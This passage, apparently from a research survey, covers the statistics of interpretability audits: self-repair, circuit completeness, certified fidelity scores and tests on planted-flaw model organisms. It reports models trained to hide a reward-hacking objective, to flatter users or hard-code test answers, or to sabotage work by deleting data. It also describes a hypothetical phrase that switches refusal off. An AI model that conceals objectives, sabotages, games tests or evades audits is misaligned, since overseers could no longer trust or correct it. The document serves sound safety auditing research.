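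Researchers can test every subset of a group of neurons if the group is small enough. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports such tests on selected groups in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

A test that takes less compute is to remove the whole circuit from the model once and see whether the behaviour disappears. This would catch the mistake of the auditor who found only head A. But if every route to the answer depends on one early component, a circuit containing only that component would pass, because removing it destroys the behaviour. That circuit would still leave out nearly everything that happens afterwards.

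### Backup heads and self-repair

The first large circuit that anyone studied had this kind of redundancy. To check that they had found every head that copies the right name in the Mary and John task, Wang and colleagues removed all three copying heads at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The researchers then examined how the eight most influential of these heads behaved in the intact model. Four resembled the original copying heads. Two others copied both names equally, one attended more to the wrong name, and one seemed to track and copy the subjects of clauses, so nobody could have identified all eight as backups from their normal behaviour.

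*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same thing in factual recall, where knocking out one attention layer caused another to increase its effect. This is a puzzling result of training, since nobody knocks out layers in ordinary use. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extends the finding beyond selected tasks by ablating individual heads in Pythia-1B across a million tokens of ordinary text. For many heads in the later layers, other parts of the model made up for the loss, but imperfectly, usually leaving a small but noticeable effect on the output.

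Self-repair leads auditors to underestimate both the main heads, because backups compensate when they are ablated, and the backups, because they stay dormant until then. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that no score based only on activations, gradients and single-component ablations of the intact model can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They construct a case in which the two are identical on all three measurements.

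Their solution is to measure each component twice. If $S$ is the set of main heads and $E$ is the size of the change in the output, the score for component $u$ is

$$\text{score}(u) = E(\text{removing } u \text{ once } S \text{ is gone}) - E(\text{removing } u \text{ from the intact model})$$

A component scores zero if it is irrelevant or equally important in both conditions, while a backup gets a high score. On the Mary and John task, a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed three different heads, causing similar damage, the 94% figure fell to 40%. This suggests that the method finds backups for the particular heads removed and does not merely respond to disruption.

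Adding the heads it found to the circuit cut incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, which left about half of the gap in one of the best-studied circuits in the field. The method also requires removing the main heads first, so an auditor who has found none cannot use it.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search for the circuits that handle the concept of being alive. In each of four models, the researchers removed the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 and ran the same search on what remained. The best new circuits recovered almost none of the behaviour. This is decent evidence against a second compact circuit, though the search could have missed a backup spread thinly over many components. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a less reassuring result, in which twenty searches found several circuits for the same task with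 little overlap between them.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain why standard searches miss backups. They treat a circuit as a combination of three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums them. They built a tiny two-head transformer to show how each gate responds when one or both heads stop working.

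| Heads working | AND gate's output | OR gate's output | ADDER gate's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Head 1 only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Head 2 only | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most searches use noising, which starts from the top row and patches corrupted activations into a working run one connection at a time. Removing one head changes the AND gate's output from 1 to 0, so the search finds both of its heads. The OR gate's output stays at 1, so neither of its heads appears to matter. Denoising starts from the bottom row and patches working activations into a corrupted run. Restoring one head changes the OR gate's output from 0 to 1 but leaves the AND gate's output at 0. The ADDER gate's output changes under both methods.

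Some search programs test connections one at a time and keep each discarded connection out while they test the rest. They will find one head of the OR gate, because the last head left is indispensable, but which one depends on the order of testing. This helps explain why repeated searches on the same model can return different circuits.

Chen and colleagues run both kinds of search. They class a connection as AND if it is found only by noising, OR if it is found only by denoising, and ADDER if it is found by both. The final circuit combines the results of the two searches. They tested this on GPT-2 Small with three tasks, three search programs and circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing the combined circuit damaged the model more than removing a noising circuit of the same size, as expected if the combined circuit includes more of the backups.

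The combined circuits also varied less when the researchers repeated the searches with 30 random seeds. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the Mary and John task, pairs of noising circuits differed by about 22 more connections than pairs of combined circuits with one search program, about 90 more with another, and about 5 more with the third. In the circuit they examined closely, the connections into an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function, as one would expect of backups.

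The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits. An auditor who looked only at faithfulness would have had no reason to prefer the combined circuits, even though they were more complete. Chen and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to show that their method is better.

Sorting connections into gates also depends on both searches returning the same number of connections. If one returns many more, the method misclassifies some ADDER connections as AND or OR. The three gates also don't cover everything a network might do. For example, a component might need any two of its three inputs. Neither removing one input from a working run nor restoring one to a corrupted run would change its output, so an auditor who tests the inputs one at a time will miss all three with either test.

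### Three claims of absence

"The model does not do this" can mean several things. The table separates three versions, using the example of a medical model whose developer says that it does not set doses according to the patient's race.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Main way it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not represent the patient's race | Probes fail at every layer, and the same probes succeed on a model known to represent it | The model stores the information in a form that the probes cannot read |
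| The model represents race but does not use it on the tested cases | Changing the representation, and any copies of it, leaves the dose unchanged | A backup or a second copy carries the information |
| The model could not use race on any case in its intended use | A proof or a complete check of the cases, or failing that a determined search for exceptions | An untested case sets off a different mechanism |

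Developers can rarely claim that a model doesn't represent something. If a patient's notes mention race, the model represents that word as soon as it reads the notes. The claim makes more sense for knowledge that would have to come from training, such as a toxin recipe that the developer filtered out of the data. Even then, a failed probe is as ambiguous as Mueller and colleagues' failed search for the carried 1 in addition.

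The auditor has to intervene on the model's internals to show that it represents race but does not use it. A behavioural test is easier when the notes state the patient's race, because the auditor can change the word and see whether the dose changes. Interventions become more useful when the model might infer race from a name or an address, which the auditor cannot change without altering other things. In either case, the conclusion covers only the cases tested. If the auditor changes one component at a time, other components can compensate and hide the effect, which is known as self-repair.

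Safety cases usually need the strongest version of the claim, because a deployed model will receive inputs that nobody tested. An auditor can check every input if there are only a thousand of them, as in the addition task that Pîslar and colleagues studied. For a language model, the realistic option is to try hard to make the mechanism appear, including by training the model to use it. METR criticised Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 because its evidence about the model's ability to obfuscate was limited and did not rely on strong methods such as fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Failing to produce the mechanism after a serious attempt is more informative than succeeding, because a success may only show that the training taught the model something new.

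Finding a complete circuit for one behaviour doesn't show that the model has no other mechanism controlling it. Suppose an auditor finds a complete circuit for how a model refuses harmful requests and checks every subset of it, but the model also has a separate mechanism that switches refusal off when a prompt contains a particular phrase. If no test prompt contains the phrase, the mechanism stays inactive and its output is the same on all of them. Replacing that output with its average changes nothing, so the mechanism doesn't affect the incompleteness score. The circuit scores perfectly and is complete for the tested prompts, even though the model has another way of deciding whether to refuse.

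### Audits of models with planted flaws

How informative a clean audit is depends on the audit's sensitivity, which is the chance that it finds a flaw that is really there. A flawed model will pass an audit with 30% sensitivity 70% of the time and an audit with 95% sensitivity 5% of the time, even though the two clean reports may read the same. This also applies to probes, circuit searches, and monitors that watch for features of high concern.

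Researchers estimate sensitivity by auditing model organisms, which are models with flaws they planted themselves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking and to conceal this objective. Reward hacking means earning high scores in training in ways the developers did not intend. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because access to the training data could also explain the three teams' success.

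Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tested AI agents on the same challenge. A single agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden objective 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Agents tended to fixate on their early hypotheses, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the figure to 42%. Interpretability and a tool for searching the training data were both key to finding the objective. A different agent, which looks for concerning behaviour through large numbers of conversations, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a human had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

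These experiments used few flaws. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours that it would not readily admit to, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests. They ran an AI investigator 16 times on every model with each set of tools, giving it ten guesses at the behaviour in each run. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which uses a helper model to write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

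Tools that read or change the model's internals did less well. On the group of models where they helped most, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered the rate by three or four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but were valuable in particular cases. In one model biased against AI regulation, they increased successful runs from 1 of 16 to 8 of 16.

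Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools often produced relevant evidence that the investigator failed to use. For a model that cheats at programming by hard-coding test answers, the autoencoder picked out features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A safety case therefore depends on the sensitivity of the whole audit, including whoever reads the output. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one would probably have made better use of the evidence.

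Anthropic has also tested the kind of audit it runs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. Two other versions were benign. An automated agent generated about 2,100 transcripts of each model's behaviour. Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

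Bowman classified all five correctly, with more than 97% confidence that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company and less than 50% for each benign model. The automated agent alone would have caught only one saboteur. It nearly always flagged the sabotage correctly in individual transcripts, but lost the evidence when it summarised and averaged thousands of them. The audit was behavioural, so it provides no direct evidence about interpretability. It was also easy in one important respect, because Treutlein and colleagues did not train the saboteurs to hide their sabotage.

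### What three detections out of three can show

If an audit detects each saboteur independently with probability $s$, it detects all three with probability $s^3$. An audit with 90% sensitivity would do this 73% of the time, and one with 50% sensitivity would still do it about one time in eight. The usual one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of $s$ at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

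$$s^3 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = 0.05^{1/3} \approx 0.37$$

At that level of confidence, the result cannot rule out that the audit misses nearly two thirds of saboteurs. The same calculation gives the number of consecutive detections a developer would need for a stronger claim.

| Flaws detected, with no misses | Lower bound on sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
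| 299 | 99% |

Detection rates also need to be read alongside false alarm rates, since an auditor who flagged every model would catch every saboteur. Bowman flagged neither of the two benign models, but with so few, the 95% upper bound on the false alarm rate is 78%. Working alone, the automated agent caught one of the three saboteurs, so the 95% lower bound on its sensitivity is below 2%.

The calculation ignores Bowman's stated confidence, which is additional evidence. Finding several clear examples of sabotage in each model is stronger evidence than three correct guesses, so 37% should not be taken as the best estimate. But the calculation also treats the three saboteurs as a random sample of the flaws that matter, which is optimistic because all three were overt and started from the same model. The bound therefore applies only to saboteurs of that kind, not to subtler ones.

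Trials are easy to overcount for the same reason. The four teams in the experiment by Marks and colleagues all audited one model, so their results show only how often teams find that model's flaw. The 56 models in *AuditBench* have only 14 behaviours among them. Running an audit a thousand times on one model organism would give a very precise estimate of the audit's sensitivity, but only to one flaw.

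### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

The main argument for model organisms is that there is no good alternative. Measuring how often an audit misses a flaw requires knowing that the flaw is there, and nobody knows about the natural flaws that every audit has missed. Researchers can also make planted flaws more realistic. Treutlein and colleagues trained their saboteurs on records of real work at Anthropic instead of invented tasks. The methods also find things in models that nobody tampered with. Anthropic reports that its conversational agent surfaced behaviours in Claude 4 models that the company later described in the models' system card.

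The usual counterargument is that planted flaws are too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small, interpretable part of the model's representations. A flaw that emerged gradually throughout training might be spread more widely, and a tool that relies on detecting traces of recent fine-tuning would then miss it.

Planted flaws can also be too hard to find, because the training that plants them damages the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reviews 11 earlier studies, all of which checked whether the planted behaviour was present, but none of which fully reported whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation. The paper also examines 80 published models that had learned hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Their conversation quality had dropped to 86% of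 the original model's, and their written reasoning scored only 47% for naturalness.

They retrained all 80 models with a gentler method and tried nine interpretability tools on both versions. One simple tool reads a model's intermediate activations as if they were its final predictions. Its success at recovering the hidden rule improved most in the models that had regained the most general ability. In a separate set of 19 models, the tool's success had a correlation of 0.76 with how much general knowledge the model had kept. This evidence is only correlational, but it suggests that some interpretability tools may work better on undamaged models than tests on damaged ones imply.

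The errors can therefore go in either direction, and nobody knows which is larger for a given audit. A developer cannot assume that an audit will detect natural flaws at least as often as planted ones. Using several training methods to make the model organisms helps, because a tool that succeeds on only one kind is probably detecting something about how the researchers made it. On *AuditBench*, average success across the tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest kind of model to 22.2% on the hardest, and Sheshadri and colleagues say they do not know which kind future models will resemble.

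Natural flaws discovered after an audit provide a more direct check, but they are rare and cannot be scheduled. The cheating METR observed in Claude Opus 4.6 is one example.

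## Sampling error, chance baselines and certified scores

Small samples limit the precision of fidelity scores, as they do for estimates of an audit's sensitivity. If a researcher tries 200 swaps and 180 give the predicted output, the score for those swaps is exactly 90%. But a safety case needs the score over all the swaps the researcher could have tried, and 90% is only an estimate of it.

What the researcher is estimating depends on two sampling rules. The input distribution, $\mathcal{D}$, determines which prompts the researcher tests, and the intervention distribution, $\Pi$, determines which internal changes they make. If $Y(x, i)$ is the result of one test on input $x$ with intervention $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the true score is

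$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, i \sim \Pi}\left[Y(x, i)\right]$$

For interchange intervention accuracy, $Y$ is 1 when the output matches the algorithm's prediction and 0 when it doesn't. More tests bring the estimate closer to $\theta$, but changing either distribution changes $\theta$ itself.

### How many tests a score needs

Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that works for any score between 0 and 1. The average of $n$ independent tests is within $\varepsilon$ of the true score, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, if

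$$n \geq \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

At 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the natural logarithm $\log(2/\delta)$ is 3.69. A margin of ±0.05 then requires $3.69/0.005$, or about 740 tests, and a margin of ±0.01 requires about 18,400.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a cautious bound because it allows for results that vary as much as possible. If all 740 tests succeed, it supports a true score of at least 95%, while an exact calculation for yes-or-no results supports at least 99.5%.

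Hoeffding's margin also requires independent tests, which can be hard to get. A researcher with 100 inputs can form 9,900 ordered pairs of base and source, but each input appears in 198 of them, so one unusual input affects many results. Templates cause a bigger problem. The 100,000 sentences in the Mary and John study came from 15 templates. If a circuit's score depends mainly on the template, and the claim is about English sentences in general, the effective sample size is closer to 15, which gives a margin of ±0.35.

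### Stopping at a good moment

The auditor has to choose the number of tests, $n$, before seeing any results. Suppose the true score is 85% and the auditor wants to report 90%. If the auditor commits to 740 tests, the chance of scoring 90% or more is less than one in a thousand. But an auditor who checks after every ten tests, and stops as soon as the running score reaches 90%, has a 54% chance of stopping at the first check and another chance at each later one.

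Reporting a confidence interval doesn't solve this. The 5% error rate applies to one interval at one sample size, and every additional check is another chance for the interval to miss the true score. An honest auditor can easily make this mistake by looking at results as they come in and stopping when they seem clear.

### Certified Interventional Fidelity

In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Amir Asiaee describes a procedure that lets auditors check as often as they like. The auditor first states the quantity to estimate, including both distributions and the score. For a claim that a simplified model matches a network, the score is the disagreement $Z$ between their outputs after corresponding interventions. The average of $Z$ is the risk $R$, and fidelity is $F = 1 - R$.

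The auditor then computes a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each test. With 95% probability, all of them contain the true value. The simplest way to build one is to divide the 5% error rate among all possible stopping points, giving the $n$th check a share of

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

These shares of the error rate add up to $\delta$, however long the auditor keeps testing. Because each share is so small, each interval has to be wider, so a margin of ±0.05 takes about 4,170 tests instead of 740.

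#### Betting bounds

Asiaee also uses a cheaper method that takes advantage of results that vary little. Suppose a sceptic says that the true score is only 0.90. The auditor starts with one unit of money and bets against the sceptic before each test, at odds that would be fair if the sceptic were right. After $n$ tests the auditor's capital is

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \left(1 + \lambda_t (Y_t - m)\right)$$

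where $m$ is the sceptic's figure, $Y_t$ is the result of test $t$, and $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet. If the sceptic is right, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. So if it does reach 20, the auditor can reject 0.90 with 95% confidence, regardless of how often they checked. The confidence interval contains every value of $m$ that the auditor has not rejected in this way.

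The method allows bets of up to 0.5. At that size, a success multiplies the capital by $1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 1.05$, so 62 successes in a row bring it above 20. In Asiaee's experiments, an explanation that was never wrong needed 64 tests rather than 62 because the bets start small. With the simpler confidence sequence, it needed 889. A failure at the largest bet multiplies the capital by 0.55, which cancels the gains from about 12 successes.

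#### Importance weighting

An auditor who wants to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail has to weight the results, because the plain average would reflect the auditor's choices instead of $\Pi$. The auditor draws each intervention from $\Pi$ with probability $1 - \alpha$ and from a distribution of their own choosing with probability $\alpha$. Each result's weight is the intervention's probability under $\Pi$ divided by its probability under the mixture, and is at most $1/(1-\alpha)$.

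Suppose 1% of interventions always fail and the rest always succeed, so fidelity is 99%. An auditor who sets $\alpha$ to 0.3 and uses that entire share on the failing kind will see a success rate of about 69%. Each success has a weight of $1/0.7$, or about 1.43, and multiplying $0.693 \times 1.43$ gives the correct 99%.

Targeting did not help much in practice. A targeted method, which learned from earlier failures, took a median of 118 tests to show that one poor explanation had a fidelity below 0.70, while ordinary sampling took 88. But this explanation was wrong after almost half of the interventions, so failures were easy to find without targeting. Targeting would probably help more when failures are rare, which is the case that matters most for safety.

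#### The certification rule

To certify $F \geq F_0$, the auditor keeps testing until the lower end of the interval reaches $F_0$. If the budget runs out first, the result is "not certified". Fidelity may still be at least $F_0$, because the auditor may have run too few tests to show it.

Asiaee checked the guarantee by looking at the results after every ten tests and stopping as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. Over 500 runs, the 95% betting intervals still contained the true value 96.6% of the time.

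### One explanation, scores of 0.984 and 0.559

The main experiment used a small digit-recognition network. Each simplified version either kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer or merged the layer into 256 new units. Asiaee then set each of those units, with a fixed probability, to its value on another image, and checked whether the full and simplified networks still gave the same answer.

| How the 256 units were chosen | Fidelity, 10% swapped | Fidelity, 50% swapped | Tests to certify 0.90 at 10% |
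|---|---|---|---|
| Merging units | 0.984 | 0.559 | 93 |
| Keeping the most variable units | 0.990 | 0.689 | 64 |
| Keeping units at random | 0.954 | 0.521 | 249 |

At 50%, none could be certified at 0.90. The scores of 0.984 and 0.559 are accurate estimates of different quantities, so more testing would not reconcile them. If a developer plans to disable a large part of a mechanism, the lower score is probably more relevant. The higher score may partly reflect a floor, because swapping a tenth of the units probably leaves many answers unchanged.

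The choice of score matters more when the interventions are severe. With 50% of units swapped, one comparison gave a fidelity of 0.674 when the score counted disagreements and 0.578 when it used a capped KL divergence, and the two confidence intervals didn't overlap. The intervals did overlap when 20% of units or fewer were swapped.

In the last row of the table, keeping a random half of the units can be certified at 0.90 in 249 tests, even though no one would propose it as an explanation.

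A second experiment used the Mary and John task. Asiaee ran GPT-2 Small on corrupted sentences, replaced the activations of selected heads with those from the original sentences, and measured how much of the logit difference this restored.

| Heads restored | Average recovery | Tests to certify 0.90 | Tests to certify 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

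Restoring the three name-copying heads restores an answer that earlier parts of the model have already worked out. Their high score is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't show how the model found the answer. At a threshold of 0.90, a certificate for these three heads is almost as easy to obtain as one for all 13. A certificate shows only that an explanation's score meets the threshold, and both explanations can meet it.

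The procedure also requires scores between 0 and 1, so Asiaee counts any recovery above 100% as 100%. This hides cases where a circuit shows more of a behaviour than the full model does. If a circuit recovers 200% on half of the prompts and 90% on the other half, it still gets a high average score of 95%.

Asiaee says that certification solves only the estimation problem and does not show whether an explanation captures the network's causal structure. *PLOT* (2026), which describes a method for locating variables in networks, similarly says that high interchange intervention accuracy supports the proposed match on the tested pairs but does not establish an exact abstraction.

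### Hypothesis tests on six published circuits

If a random half of a layer can be certified, a circuit's score should be compared with what random circuits achieve. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, made this comparison for six circuits. Two were synthetic, in compiled transformers like the one Miller and colleagues used. The other four were circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models:

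- the Mary and John circuit;
- the Greater-Than circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year;
- an induction circuit, which continues repeated text;
- a docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in a description of Python code.

Each test starts from a null hypothesis, which the researchers reject if the data would be sufficiently unlikely under it. For the first three tests in the table, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so a circuit passes if the researchers fail to reject the hypothesis. For the last two, it describes a circuit that is not much better than a random one, so a circuit passes if they reject the hypothesis.

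| Test | Null hypothesis | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40% to 60% of inputs | Both synthetic circuits |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the rest of the model's performance is unrelated to the full model's | Both synthetic circuits, induction |
| Minimality | Removing any connection in the circuit does more damage than removing at least 90% of randomly added connections | Both synthetic circuits, induction, docstring |
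| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | All four discovered circuits, depending on the size of the random circuits |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit at most 90% of the time | All four, against random circuits from the rest of the model |

Shi and colleagues found that the Mary and John circuit and the Greater-Than circuit both failed all three of the ideal tests. But both were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, which is strong evidence that their faithfulness was not due to chance. The researchers could remove about half of the connections in the Greater-Than circuit, and about a fifth in the Mary and John circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

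A circuit is more likely to pass the ideal tests if the auditor collects less data, which is awkward for a safety case. With only five inputs, no circuit could fail the equivalence test at the usual 5% level. The null hypothesis allows a circuit to have a 60% chance of outscoring the model on each input, and such a circuit would outscore the model on all five about 8% of the time, which is above the 5% cutoff. Shi and colleagues did not study how often these tests miss a real difference. An auditor who reports a pass should therefore also report how large a difference the test could have detected.

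The equivalence test also considers only how often the circuit scores higher than the model, not the size of the difference. A circuit that scored slightly below the model on every input would fail, while one that scored far above the model on half the inputs and far below it on the rest would pass.

The partial necessity results depend on where the random circuits come from. When Shi and colleagues drew them from the whole model, the docstring circuit no longer passed. When the replacement values came from altered prompts, ablating the whole model did less damage than ablating just the Greater-Than circuit or just the Mary and John circuit. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

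### Circuits that change when the data change

The tests so far take the circuit as given, but the circuit is itself the result of a search on a sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated such searches on 100 bootstrap samples, which they made by drawing prompts at random from the original set and allowing repeats. They used three language models and three tasks, and measured the overlap between the connections $A$ and $B$ of two circuits with the Jaccard index:

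$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Méloux and colleagues found an average Jaccard index of 0.561 between circuits. Two circuits with 100 connections each would have about the same index if they shared 72 connections, out of 128 distinct ones. On average, the circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts.

The circuits were more stable on newly generated prompts (0.790) and on paraphrased ones (0.799). Oddly, new prompts changed the circuits less than resampling the old ones did, possibly because a bootstrap sample leaves out over a third of the original prompts and so contains less information. The paraphrasing average also excludes one of the three tasks, subject-verb agreement, on which one model's circuits disagreed with the model about three quarters of the time.

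Changing the search settings had larger effects. In one model, a Greater-Than circuit with ten connections shared only three with a reference circuit of 28 (an index of 0.086), although both circuits disagreed with the model on about a fifth of prompts. For the Mary and John task, one pair of circuits shared only one connection (an index of 0.071), but each had fewer than ten connections and disagreed with the model on about 69% of prompts, so both were poor circuits.

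Méloux and colleagues traced part of the instability to the individual measurements. In GPT-2 Small, the exact effect of removing a connection varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of about half its average. For the fast approximations that most searches use, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the error to about 5% of the average effect for the exact measurement and about 10% for the approximations. But a search then applies a cutoff, and even a small error can move a borderline connection in or out of the circuit.

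They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Their own averages are all below 0.8, two of them narrowly. They also note that instability does not prove that several mechanisms fit equally well, because small samples or approximation error may cause some of it.

#### Better scoring and different templates

Better methods remove some of the instability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) replaced the usual way of scoring connections with one that follows more closely how each activation changes between the corrupted and original prompts. Circuits from different samples then overlapped at least as much as before, and often more.

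Rephrasing was a harder problem. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the prompt templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. In one case, patching a circuit should have encouraged plural verbs but encouraged singular ones on another prompt. Wu, Tonin and Cevher conclude that finding one comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible, since people can phrase the task in unlimited ways. An auditor may therefore learn little about a new template from a precise score on a few others.

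Bayat Makou and colleagues give a reason to be less pessimistic. They searched for sequence-copying circuits using common words in some runs and rare words in others. The 75 circuits differed in structure, but a circuit found on one set of words generally worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most word sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When the researchers trained small transformers to use two separate mechanisms, their method did detect the difference.

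One study changed the template and the other changed the words, so both may be right. But most of the evidence from Wu, Tonin and Cevher is about which connections the circuits share, and low overlap doesn't prove that the computations differ. An auditor can check this directly by testing each template's circuit on all the other templates.

#### Guarantees about the circuit itself

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee about a circuit's membership instead of its score. They repeat the search on many random subsets of the data and keep a component only if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the results. They exclude components that are absent equally often and make no decision about the rest. If each example has probability $p$ of being left out of a subset, the decisions they do make are guaranteed, at a chosen confidence level, to survive any

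$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or substitutions in the data. With $\tau$ at 0.95 and $p$ at 0.9, $r$ is 5. If each subset left out only half of the examples, $r$ would be 0. Five changes are very few in a dataset of thousands, and far fewer than when an auditor draws a new sample. The method still seems useful, because the resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer components and were up to 56% more accurate.

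A circuit can be stable or have a certified average score and still fail on some inputs. Even small perturbations can make a circuit unfaithful, according to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which proposes searching for circuits with provable guarantees.

### The dead salmon and randomised networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain that appeared to respond. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

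Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has the same problem. They gave BERT, an older language model, random weights and ran it on 300 film reviews. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than guessing. The random network had learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations still depended on the words in each review, so a probe could pick up information already in the input.

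Their remedy is to run the same method on randomised copies of the network and compare the scores. If $B$ is the number of copies, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as high as the real network}}{B + 1}$$

The test compared the real network with 20 copies. If the real network beats all of them, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

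The comparison with random copies removed some findings and left others. Sentiment probes beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. Part-of-speech probes passed the test only in the middle layers. In a different model, a probe for the location of named places clearly beat probes on the random copies in the last layers.

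An auditor should do the same with flexible alignment searches such as DAS, which share this weakness. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues call their test "a very low bar". Passing it shows that training contributed to the score, but not that the explanation is correct.

### Reporting the best of many candidates

The salmon's lesson about multiple tests applies whenever an auditor tries several explanations and reports the best. Suppose ten circuits all have a true score of 85%, and the auditor tests each one on a separate set of 100 prompts. Any one of them has about a 10% chance of scoring 90% or more. The chance that at least one does is

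$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

The auditor could then report a 90% circuit without making any mistake in testing it. In practice, the candidates may be layers, random seeds, search settings or alternative algorithms, and researchers don't always report the ones that did worse. The Alpaca study, for example, kept the best of three runs. How much this raises a score depends on whether researchers choose the best candidate using the same data they use to calculate its reported score.

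The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. With $K$ candidates, Hoeffding's formula becomes

$$n \geq \frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For a margin of ±0.05 at 95% confidence, a single candidate needs about 740 tests, while 1,000 candidates need about 2,120 each, or over two million in total. Asiaee suggests dropping clearly inferior candidates early, or using methods that limit the share of false discoveries instead of trying to prevent every one. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of that field, invites statisticians to develop such methods for screening thousands of neurons.

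The same correction means that the comparison with randomised networks needs more random copies. An auditor who tests 12 layers needs a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.004, for a layer to pass. With 20 copies the lowest possible p-value is about 0.048, so no layer could pass, however good its score. The auditor would need at least 239 copies.

A less demanding solution is to choose the best candidate on one set of prompts and measure its score on a new set. About 740 new tests are enough for a margin of ±0.05, no matter how many candidates the auditor tried, as long as they test only the winner and report whatever score it gets. If they dislike the score and then test the runner-up, they are selecting again and need another correction.

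## Whether a high score identifies the mechanism

An auditor can test an explanation on thousands of fresh prompts, find that it predicts the effects of 99% of interventions to within a percentage point, and still have the wrong mechanism, because another explanation might have scored just as well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data, together with stated assumptions, leave only one possible value for it. Similarly, a measured effect identifies a mechanism only under assumptions that rule out the other mechanisms that fit equally well, and more data cannot replace those assumptions.

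### Aligning any algorithm with any network

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) depends on the alignment map between the algorithm and the network. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses only rotations as maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this, and a researcher could use any reversible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, a perfect alignment exists between almost any network that solves a task and any algorithm that solves it. They make five assumptions:

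- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations. (They prove that this is almost certain for a transformer with random weights, ignoring rounding.)
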